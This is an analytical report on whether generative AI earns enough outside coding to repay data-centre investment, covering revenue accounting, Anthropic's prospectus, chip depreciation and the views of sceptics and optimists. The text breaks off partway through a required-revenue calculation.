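# Whether Generative AI Earns Enough Outside Software Engineering to Justify the Investment in It

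## What revenue, investment and market size mean here

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Programmers were among the first to pay heavily for it, and tools that write and test code are now the largest category of business spending on AI applications. These products run in data centres full of specialised chips. The companies that own the data centres are on course to spend about $848 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, including assets not used for AI, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarises a study by the research firm Exponential View. Customers will eventually have to pay for all this, and people disagree about whether customers outside software engineering pay enough, or soon will.

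Part of the dispute is about what the terms mean. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) compared published figures for the 2025 AI market, which ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, and concluded that each was correct for what it was meant to count.

### How one payment passes down the chain

In an interview published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Azeem Azhar, founder of Exponential View, divides the industry into four layers. Application companies sell a finished product. Model companies train and run the AI model behind it. Hosting companies, mostly big cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, own the data centres and rent them out. Chip companies, above all Nvidia, supply the hardware.

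A programmer pays $20 for a month of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor passes much of the work to models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which charge by the token, a small unit of text. Business Engineer reports that of every $100 Cursor's customers pay, roughly $60 goes to the model company, which pays roughly $30 of that to a cloud company. On a $20 subscription, the model company receives about $12 and pays about $6 of it to the cloud company. The cloud company uses its $6 to pay for electricity, staff and the chips it bought earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that $3 of the $6 goes towards the chips.

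| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| Model company | $12 | $6 | $6 |
| Cloud company | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Chip company | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| Total | $41 | | $20 |

The programmer spent $20, yet the four companies together report $41 of revenue. Each company's figure is correct, but their sum overstates demand for AI. Counting only what the final customer pays, or adding up only what each company keeps, avoids this error. Exponential View used the second method and reached a total of $110 billion for the year to June 2026, excluding China. It left out chip sales because the hosting company buys a chip once and uses it for years.

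The real flows are more lopsided than the Cursor example. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, reads the study as showing that about $30 billion entered the chain in the first quarter of 2026, of which application companies kept $2.5 billion, model companies $5 billion and data-centre operators $22.5 billion. Business Engineer, reading the same study, puts the data centres' share higher, at 82%. Data centres receive so much mainly because model companies rent computing to develop their next models as well as to serve current customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development.

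DeLong treats the whole $30 billion as customers' money, but Azhar says that the study's total includes what the model companies spend on renting training capacity. Investors fund some of that spending. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the rest had to come from capital it had raised. The total can therefore be somewhat larger than what users of AI have paid, even after double counting is removed.

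Many sales also bypass a layer or go back to an earlier one. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's. To avoid counting the same revenue twice, Dubach subtracts $11 billion for Microsoft's resales and $7 billion for Amazon's and Google's, though the $7 billion is an assumption and no company has disclosed the figure. Double counting is worst in hardware. Four makers of servers and networking equipment together disclose about $77 billion a year of AI revenue, but only about $10.75 billion is left after Dubach removes the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have already counted as their own sales.

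The two largest model companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, record resales differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI's reported revenue includes only the share that the cloud passes to it, while Anthropic's includes the full price (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If the cloud kept $4 of a $20 sale, OpenAI would report $16 and Anthropic would report $20.

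### Revenue, run rate and profit

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned in a period, under accounting rules, by delivering what it sold. Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue multiplied to give a yearly figure. Anthropic calculates it by taking the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplying by 13, and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes.

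A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the year. A company that earns $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December has revenue of $78 million for the year, but its run rate in December is $144 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recognised revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025. Its run rate had reached $9 billion by December.

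The run rate is the better measure of how big a business is now, but a riskier guide to what it will earn, because the latest month may not repeat. That risk is greater with usage than with subscriptions, which mostly do repeat. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, so the pace has held up so far.

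Revenue is also different from profit, which can be measured in several ways. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out some expenses that the operating figure includes, such as the shares Anthropic gives to staff. Most of the net loss was a change in the estimated value of notes that convert into shares, which took no cash out of the company. The operating figure is the most useful for judging whether selling AI covers the cost of providing it. It went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the third-quarter loss to the cost of computing rented on short contracts.

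### Capital expenditure, commitments and the life of a chip

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last several years, here mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. Running costs are what a company pays to operate from month to month, such as wages, electricity and rent. If Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase is Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent is Anthropic's running cost. This is how Anthropic could use $5.6 billion of computing in the second quarter of 2026 when its capital expenditure for the whole first half was only $482 million. Tully notes that Anthropic has begun to buy some chips itself, so its capital expenditure should grow.

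A purchase commitment is a promise to spend in later years. Anthropic's computing commitments stood at $895.4 billion in the version of its prospectus that it filed in early November 2026, and it has spent very little of that so far. Adding this figure to the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would count the same data centres twice, because those companies will use Anthropic's rent to pay for the ones they are building.

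Commitments measure risk. Anthropic must pay 70% of the $630 billion in seven large contracts that Tully examined, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers have promised it much less. As of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered, according to Kahn.

A data centre bought this year will earn money for several years, but usually not straight away. Dubach allows 18 to 24 months before new capacity brings in revenue. Comparing one year's capital expenditure with the same year's revenue therefore makes almost any building boom look unprofitable. To account for this, accountants use depreciation, which spreads an asset's price over its expected useful life. Business Engineer puts that life at six years for chips and fourteen for buildings.

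Annual depreciation depends heavily on how many years the chips last. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, with $60 billion going to chips (roughly the share that Business Engineer reports) and the rest treated as buildings. If the chips last six years, depreciation is about $12.9 billion a year. If they last three years it is $22.9 billion, and if they last eight it is $10.4 billion. The company has paid the same cash in every case, but the sooner the chips need replacing, the more its customers must pay each year to cover their cost by then.

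In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that an AI chip has a useful life of one to three years, because better chips make it obsolete and hardware wears out, while companies write it off over five to six. The consultancy Bain estimated that by 2030 AI firms will fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. Using the shorter chip life, Kshirsagar and Chen raise that estimate to more than $1.5 trillion a year.

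Rental prices, however, suggest that chips keep their value for longer, at least for now. Nvidia's T4 chips still earn a gross rental yield of 42% at eight years old, according to Business Engineer. The price of renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, fell to $1.70 an hour in mid-2025 but had climbed back to $2.40 a year later. Chips that were worthless after three years would not rent at these prices. But chips are in short supply, and if cloud companies overbuild, old chips are likely to be the first to stand idle. On this evidence, a life of one year looks too pessimistic, while six years is plausible but unproven because most of the chips in question are much younger than that.

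Required revenue is the yearly sales that would repay an investment with a stated return over the life of the assets. It must cover depreciation, power, staff and the investors' return.

### Total addressable market

The total addressable market for a product is the most that all possible buyers could spend on it in a year. Companies seldom earn close to that amount.

Estimates of market size depend heavily on whether AI is treated as office software or as a substitute for labour. In an occupation of a million people who earn $100,000 each, selling every worker a $100-a-month software subscription would create a market of $1.2 billion a year. An estimate that treats AI as a substitute for labour starts from the wage bill, the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, which here is $100 billion a year. If AI could do a fifth of the work, and employers would pay half of what that work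 now costs them, the market would be $10 billion a year, about eight times as large.

It also matters who receives the money. For sizing markets, Dubach prefers the research firm IDC's figure of $307 billion for 2025 because it includes the labour of installing AI and fitting it to a business. That is reasonable for a consultancy looking for work, but $60 billion to $80 billion of the total goes to consulting and deployment. Software vendors never receive that money, and it doesn't help repay the investment in data centres. The research firm Gartner's figure of $1.478 trillion is even less suitable for judging whether the investment is repaid, since it includes the full price of a $1,200 phone if the phone has an AI camera filter.

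### Sorting the uses, and two questions

Paid AI products fall into four groups according to what the seller offers them for:

- Coding tools, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, write, test and maintain software.
- Creative tools make images, video, design, music or voice.
- Other professional tools serve work that is neither of these, such as law, medicine, sales and customer service.
- General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, open many kinds of task to a single subscription.

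This report groups revenue by the product sold, regardless of how the buyer uses it. A lawyer who drafts a contract in ChatGPT is paying for a general chatbot, while one who uses Claude for Legal is paying for a professional tool. Writing has no separate group, so a novelist's ChatGPT subscription counts under chatbots and a program that drafts sales emails counts under professional tools.

Revenue from general chatbots is hard to divide between coding and other uses. A ChatGPT subscription covers coding with Codex as well as help with recipes and homework, and the price doesn't show which the subscriber wanted. Company accounts are little help. Kahn reports how Anthropic's revenue splits between usage fees and subscriptions, which shows how customers pay but not what they use the models for. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the public and raw model access to other application companies, so part of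 its revenue is a cost of somebody else's coding or legal product. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, excludes AI features inside existing software from its widely quoted estimate of business spending, so the estimate misses some non-coding revenue. Non-coding revenue is therefore best given as a range, from a low estimate that counts no chatbot subscriptions as non-coding to a high one that counts them all.

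People who ask whether AI earns enough outside programming often confuse two questions: whether non-coding revenue could cover the whole investment by itself, and whether it could do so together with coding revenue. Suppose the data centres need $100 a year in revenue, coding brings in $55 and everything else brings in $50. Non-coding revenue alone would cover only half of the $100, but the combined $105 would cover all of it.

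The first test makes little sense because it requires non-coding revenue to cover the whole investment, even though the same chips serve both coding and non-coding customers. But non-coding revenue still matters. If coding could bring in at most $60 of the $100 needed, because there are only so many programmers and so much software to write, the investment would be justified only if other uses could bring in the remaining $40.

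## Four answers to the question

The dispute is about whether AI will sell enough, soon enough, and to buyers other than programmers. Few people in it deny that AI sells. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) states this doubt in its title. Stock-market investors are more hopeful. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026.

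Some people think demand outside coding is too small to support spending on this scale. Others think it is already large and growing fast enough. A third group expects the demand to arrive, but too late for whoever paid for the data centres. A fourth thinks the investment can pay off without that demand, because coding, advertising, cloud services and AI research may bring in enough.

### Too small

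Sceptics rarely set their argument out in order, but it runs roughly like this:

1. To repay the data centres, AI must earn many times what it earns now.
2. Coding brings in a large share of today's revenue, and it can't grow enough to fill the gap by itself.
3. Other kinds of work are not taking up AI at anything like the same rate, and creative markets are small.
4. So revenue will fall short, and investors will lose much of what they put in.

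On the first premise, The Economist's *Whether office workers will actually use artificial intelligence is the next challenge* estimates that AI must bring in $2.5 trillion a year by the end of the decade to cover the cost of the build-out. It brings in about $150 billion now. The Economist concludes that adoption has to keep spreading quickly, not that the boom will fail.

Investors began to worry about coding's dominance of AI use in June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Prior (2026), in *AI Coding Dominance Raises $8 Trillion Demand Questions*, reported estimates that software development accounts for between a third and a half of all the tokens businesses use. Sellers had promised that the technology would change every kind of office work, but customers were still using much of it for coding. The $8 trillion figure appears only in the headline, and Prior doesn't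 explain what it counts or who calculated it, so it adds nothing to the argument.

Coding's share of tokens may also differ from its share of revenue. A coding agent may read hundreds of files to make one change, while a law firm may pay well for a two-page answer. Even so, The Economist cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that coding accounted for over half of the combined recurring revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

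Prior adds that customers are looking for cheaper models, such as those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. If they switch, use of AI could keep growing while the leading companies' revenue does not. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, writing in Fortune (2026), estimates that competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is cutting prices by 30% to 50% a year. If prices fell by 40% a year, customers would have to buy two-thirds more tokens every year to keep revenue level.

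Even programmers' employers have begun to complain about the cost of AI. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of cost, and that Uber's chief operating officer found AI spending "harder to justify". The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) is less impressed by such stories. Uber used up its whole AI budget for 2026 within months, but he notes that it would have set that budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well. Such an overrun is evidence of demand for AI as well as of waste.

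Michael Burry, the investor best known for predicting the US housing crash, has attacked the boom all year. In June, according to NDTV, he doubted that Anthropic was worth even $1 trillion. By the start of October he was hoping for a crash that would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from selling shares, as TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reports. After Anthropic published its prospectus, Burry wrote a short note on it. *Wow, Morgan Stanley is actually telling the truth! We must be close* (Mark, 2026) quotes his view that the filing shows the whole AI boom to be "catastrophically vulnerable". The note focuses on the size of Anthropic's commitments and how closely they bind companies together, according to *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?* (Vellante, 2026).

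Anthropic has promised to pay cloud companies far more than its own customers have promised to pay it, and the cloud companies are building data centres partly because of Anthropic's promises. If the customers cut back, Anthropic still owes the cloud companies, and if Anthropic can't pay, the cloud companies have data centres without a tenant. Burry is an investor, so he may have a financial stake in the answer.

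Ed Zitron, probably the most widely quoted AI sceptic, makes a similar case. In *Exit Liquidity*, Zitron (2026) counts more than $430 billion in payments that Anthropic cannot cancel. He argues that these obligations make it a completely different company from the one that reported a profit in the second quarter. He thinks the prospectus shows Anthropic at its best, just before the payments come due.

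Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is far less worried by the same prospectus. He notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The share sale has since raised another $81.3 billion, according to Global Rift. Together those sums come to about half of the obligations that Zitron counts, before any future sales. Anthropic is therefore in no danger of defaulting soon. The danger that Burry and Zitron describe is some years away and depends on whether sales keep growing.

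Zitron's wider claims are harder to defend. In October, *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026) described the boom as hundreds of billions of dollars invested to make, perhaps, single-digit billions some day. Zitron has also told Vanity Fair that without "all of the insane financialization" language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) quotes and criticises that remark. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. For Zitron's estimate to be right, more than half of Anthropic's sales would have to be unreal, and OpenAI would have to have no real sales at all.

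His record is poor too. Luu checked his past forecasts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found many of them wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. His business interests include a public relations firm, a podcast and a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*. The paid version of the newsletter costs $70 a year. Zitron wrote in an earlier essay, *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, that he held no stocks or short positions.

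Others besides Zitron have made this case, and it predates the current coding boom. In 2024 Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs expected AI infrastructure to cost more than $1 trillion over several years, and asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Data-centre owners are now on course to spend most of that sum in 2026 alone. According to *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026), the investment bank Jefferies recently warned that the most likely outcome is massive destruction of US capital.

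The sceptics have not established their third premise. Coding's lead shows where AI has sold best so far, but there would be the same lead if programmers were simply the first to adopt it.

### On course

Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's investors, thinks software engineers were first and other workers are following. Its *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reported on November 3 that business spending on using AI had grown more than fivefold in a year, and that 55% of the added spending came from new budgets. The second figure matters more, because if AI only took money from existing software, the software budget would cap its revenue. With new money the cap is much higher, though nobody yet knows how high.

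Agents are the second part of Menlo's case. Software companies have usually charged by the user, so a firm with 500 employees buys at most 500 subscriptions. The seller of an agent can charge for the work the agent does, and one employee may have a dozen agents running at once. Spending then rises with the amount of work a company gives to AI, regardless of how many people it employs. Menlo concludes that AI is enlarging the market far more than it is replacing what companies already buy.

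Menlo also reports that businesses now pay $1.70 to use AI for every $1 that goes into training models, and says that agents are "already paying back" the investment in development. That overstates the evidence, because the ratio leaves out the cost of the computing that serves customers. If that computing costs 80 cents for every $1 of training, a company spends $1.80 to bring in $1.70. Menlo also has an interest in a favorable reading. It published the report 16 days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and its website now congratulates the company "from your partners".

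The share of this spending that lies outside coding depends on whether chatbots are counted. According to Menlo's report, coding tools account for 44% of what businesses spend on AI applications. That leaves 56% for everything else, but only 24% if chatbots are excluded, so optimists and sceptics can both cite the report accurately.

Evans gives the optimists a better argument than the growth rate. He calls coding only the first big general use of the technology, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already had a combined run rate of $30 billion at the end of 2025, before coding agents began to work. Anthropic accounted for about $9 billion of that and OpenAI, whose main product is a general chatbot, for the rest. So AI was already a large business before the surge in coding, even if some of those early customers were programmers.

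Falling prices, which trouble the sceptics, have not reduced total spending so far. The price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to an index that Fortune (2026) cites. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. Companies respond to cheap tokens by running more agents and automating more work. This could stop once they run out of work worth automating, but the index shows no sign of that.

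OpenAI, which also has an interest in the answer, argues that most customers have barely started. Its *Enterprise signals* compares the tenth of firms that use OpenAI's products most heavily with firms in the middle. In June 2026 the heavy users generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user, and OpenAI takes the difference as room for growth. It may be, but the ratio was only 2.6 in January, so the middle firms have been falling further behind. The gap is also widest in information and technology, where one would expect the most programmers. These figures fit the view that AI is spreading slowly from a few enthusiastic firms at least as well as they fit OpenAI's view.

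An outside forecast supports the optimists. Oxford Economics' *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026) forecasts that American businesses will raise their yearly spending on AI from $230 billion to more than $1.75 trillion by 2030. Spending would have to grow by about two-thirds a year for four years. American businesses alone would then supply at least 70% of The Economist's $2.5 trillion, although part of their spending would go to IT services rather than to the owners of data centres.

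Menlo does not address the risk that companies will cut these new budgets. A company that created a budget last year to try something out can abolish it next year with less disruption than if it had replaced its payroll system. Whether the spending continues depends on what buyers get for it, and Slok has doubts about that.

### Coming, but perhaps too late

Slok expects AI to pay off outside the technology industry eventually, but he worries about how long it will take. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he argued that software companies can put AI to work quickly, while most other firms first have to deal with regulation, protect their data and rearrange how people work. Investors, meanwhile, have priced shares on the assumption that the returns will come soon. If they don't, Slok expects a "painful repricing".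 Customers matter as much as shareholders, because "companies will slow their AI spending if they don't see ROI quickly" (ROI is return on investment).

By October Slok was blunter, writing in a note that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026). Profit margins had risen at the largest technology companies and stayed flat elsewhere, and he saw other companies starting to treat tokens as a cost to control. Slok's employer invests in the markets he writes about, though it is hard to say which answer would benefit it.

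His position is consistent with his remarks about the Jevons paradox. Spending on AI can rise for a while, but not forever, without profits rising outside the companies that sell it.

Rogelberg describes a case that shows why the wait can be long. Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at the Wharton School, studied how the digital services company Ricoh used AI to process insurance claims. Ricoh paid consultants about $500,000 and spent $200,000 a month on the AI, and the work cost three times as much as it would have by hand. The staff shrank only from 44 to 39. The division's productivity eventually tripled, but Cappelli says that it "took a hell of a long time to do". The AI's seller received $2.4 million a year from Ricoh, but another firm looking at Ricoh's first months might well have decided to keep processing its claims by hand.

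Time saved doesn't turn into profit by itself, either. Boston Consulting Group surveyed about 12,000 frontline employees in 2026, and 42% reported that regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week. Half said they did not spend the freed time on more strategic work.

A delay that would hardly matter to society can wipe out an investor's profit, even if the technology works just as well. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and can earn $25 million a year, after running costs, for the six years its chips last. If it has customers from the first day, it earns $150 million. If they come two years late, it earns $100 million, and the owners wait six years just to get their money back.

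In the summer of 2026, Dave Vellante, an analyst at theCUBE Research, and his team named 2029 as the year when the AI bubble was at highest risk of bursting. They argued that it was most likely to burst if the supply of computing caught up with demand before businesses had found ways to make money from it. At the time supply was short and investors were still willing to lend and buy shares, so the team thought a soft landing was possible. On October 31 Vellante added that a soft landing depends on changes inside ordinary companies, in the work they do, the people they need and what their customers will pay for. SiliconANGLE, which publishes his analysis, advertises events with technology suppliers such as IBM and Dell, so it has reason to hope for a soft landing.

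Nobody can know yet whether 2029 will be worse than 2028 or 2030. The forecast's condition is the useful part because anyone can check it over time. Rising rental prices for H100 chips suggest that the surplus had not arrived by mid-2026.

Zitron quotes Slok's October note with approval but interprets the same margins differently. Slok thinks the profits are late. Zitron thinks four years is long enough to show whether a product works, and he sees talk of slow adoption as a way to change the rules whenever results disappoint. Vellante's reply, in effect, is that the benefits of the personal computer and the internet also took years to appear. History supports Slok insofar as slow returns don't prove a technology useless. But Zitron also has a point, because a forecast that always puts the payoff a few years away can never be proven wrong. Anyone who expects a later payoff should name a year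 by which it must arrive, as Vellante more or less has.

### Not needed

The investment in AI could succeed even if artists, musicians and lawyers never pay much for AI, because very little of the money went into products specifically for them. The chips used to generate songs can also be used to write code or choose advertisements, and a model trained for one kind of work is usually of some use for others. If coding, advertising, cloud services and AI research bring in enough revenue, the owners don't need any from art and music.

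Anthropic comes close to this position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", usually called recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop better AI, which then helps develop the next version. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

This could repay investors in two ways. If AI makes Anthropic's research more productive, the company gets more from its largest computing expense. And if the models then improve faster, they may become able to do work that nobody will pay for today. To an investor who believes this, current markets for products such as AI music matter little.

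However, AI that does research for Anthropic brings in no money until someone outside the company pays for the better models it produces. If revenue from coding has a ceiling, those buyers must eventually come from other lines of work. Automating AI research would make those markets easier to win, but Anthropic would still need them.

Competition is a further problem. Anthropic's claim that it would lose without self-improving AI implies that its rivals may build it too. If several companies do, each has to keep spending to keep up, and customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. The claim also comes from a prospectus, which a company writes to sell its shares and fills partly with warnings to protect itself from lawsuits, so neither the ambition nor the fear is a neutral forecast.

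Advertising is already a huge business for two of the largest investors. Luu gives Meta's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $117 billion, 30% more than a year earlier, though its operating profit grew by only 10%. These totals don't show how much of the growth came from AI. For Google, part of the investment is defensive. NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) describes a company spending heavily to hold off AI rivals that threaten its search business, and reports that in late October its shares had their worst day ever. Vellante blamed the fall partly on disappointing advertising results. If Google's defence succeeds, the return will be advertising revenue that it would otherwise have lost, which won't be counted as AI sales.

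Cloud services contribute less to repaying the investment than they seem to. Ruth Porat, chief investment officer of Alphabet, which sells cloud computing, has publicly disputed Jefferies' warning about capital destruction. But part of what Anthropic pays cloud companies is money that programmers have already paid for Claude Code, so it is not a separate source of repayment. Only cloud customers who use the computing for their own purposes bring in additional money.

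That leaves coding to justify much of the investment, and some of its current revenue may not last. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* cites a finding that at companies with advanced AI coding tools, only 18% of spending on tokens leads to products that ship. Uber's chief operating officer said he could not yet connect heavier use of AI to more useful features for customers. Some of the other 82% presumably pays for testing, maintenance and experiments that were worth doing, but some is probably waste that employers will find and cut.

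Supporters of this argument are right that no particular profession has to pay for AI. It is much less clear that the remaining sources of revenue are big enough. If revenue from other work stays small, coding or advertising would have to grow far beyond its present size to justify the investment.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four things that evidence can at least narrow:

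- How much revenue the investment needs. At The Economist's $2.5 trillion a year, almost every existing market for AI looks small. A lower figure, from longer-lived chips or slower building, would help the optimists and those who expect coding and advertising to be enough.
- How much AI earns outside coding now. Prior counts tokens and Menlo counts dollars, and general chatbots can go on either side of the line.
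- How large each market could become. Menlo's case needs new budgets to keep growing. The sceptics expect buyers to cut back or move to cheaper models, and they think creative work too small to make up the difference.
- Whether other work will follow coding, and by when. Slok expects it to, Zitron does not, and Vellante thinks the answer needs to be visible by about 2029.

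## How much revenue the investment needs

Published estimates of the revenue that AI needs range from $200 billion in total to The Economist's $2.5 trillion a year. They differ partly because some cover one year of construction and others cover everything built up to 2030. Anyone can repeat the short calculation behind them with newer figures. It starts with how much companies are spending.

### What companies have spent and promised

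Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure from July to September 2026, 84% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their forecasts for the whole of 2026 have risen since January:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in late October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
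| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure may cover slightly different months from the others. None of the four has given a number for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

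Other totals for 2026 are higher because they count more. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate of nearly $800 billion by the data company FactSet. FactSet included customer prepayments and finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Business Engineer's $848 billion presumably also covers more companies.

The four companies used to pay for their data centres comfortably out of their own cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent 21% more on capital expenditure in the third quarter than its operations generated in cash, and it sold $41 billion of shares and bonds to investors who expect a return (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to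 negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

Anthropic raised its compute commitments again eight days after its November 2 filing, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. Its third-quarter sales ran at about $68 billion a year, which would not quite cover the $70.7 billion even if it had no other costs. It has enough cash to make up the difference for now.

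Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) classes $213.8 billion of them as conditional or terminable. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Anthropic can still leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

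OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its obligations are harder to determine. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts, but no public document shows whether OpenAI could cancel $688 billion of that. OpenAI's planned spending has also grown quickly. In February it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A company presentation from the same month, which the Financial Times reported in September, put it at $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the last figure includes infrastructure, so some of the increase may come from a change of definition.

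In that presentation OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow roughly 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If it grew steadily at that rate, OpenAI would take in about $760 billion over the five years, less than it plans to spend on computing alone. It expects to use up $278 billion of cash in that time, and its partners will finance much of the construction.

Alphabet has committed to spend more than either laboratory. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports commitments of $1.08 trillion, though this total includes energy and inventory. Like Anthropic's, these commitments overlap with the capital expenditure above.

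### How much of it is for AI

No company publishes the share of its capital expenditure that goes to AI. Google has come closest. It told investors that the "vast majority" of its third-quarter spending went to technical infrastructure to support AI. Amazon expects the majority of its $220 billion in capital expenditure to go to its cloud business, AWS, but AWS rents out ordinary storage and computing as well as AI chips. Fitzgerald puts AWS's third-quarter capital expenditure at $51.1 billion, or 65% of Amazon's $78.7 billion total. The rest of Amazon includes a very large retail and delivery business.

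Total spending would be hard to divide between generative AI and other uses even with full access to the companies' accounts. AI chips and ordinary servers can share a building and its power supply. Amazon reports that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary cloud services, and it isn't clear whether a server bought to meet that extra demand should count as AI spending. Meta has used AI for years to choose which advertisements people see, so some of its AI spending has little to do with generative AI.

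Capital expenditure also excludes some of the investment. Meta will pay only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are putting up the remaining $33 billion or so, and they also need to earn it back.

Excluding the 35% of Amazon's spending that lies outside AWS would reduce the four companies' total from $730 billion, the middle of the forecast range, to about $650 billion. If only three-quarters of the $730 billion is for AI, AI spending is about $550 billion. The calculations below use the full $730 billion. A lower AI share would reduce the required revenue proportionally.

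### From capital to required revenue

An investor who puts up capital K, wants a yearly return r and expects the equipment to last L years must collect this much each year:

K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Banks use the same formula to set equal payments on a mortgage. Suppose someone invests $100 at 10% for five years. The formula gives a yearly payment of $26.38. After a year the investor is owed $110, receives $26.38 and is still owed $83.62. After four more payments, the debt is zero.

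The owner has to make that payment from the revenue left after running costs. If running costs take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, the cash margin before depreciation is 60%, so the owner needs about $44 of revenue a year ($26.38 ÷ 0.6) for every $100 invested.

In May 2026 Dubach put the big cloud companies' planned capital expenditure for the year at close to $690 billion. At a 10% return and a five-year life, the yearly payment on that sum is about $182 billion, which takes about $303 billion of revenue at a 60% margin. With an eight-year life the required revenue falls to about $216 billion. The October forecasts raise all of these figures by about 6%:

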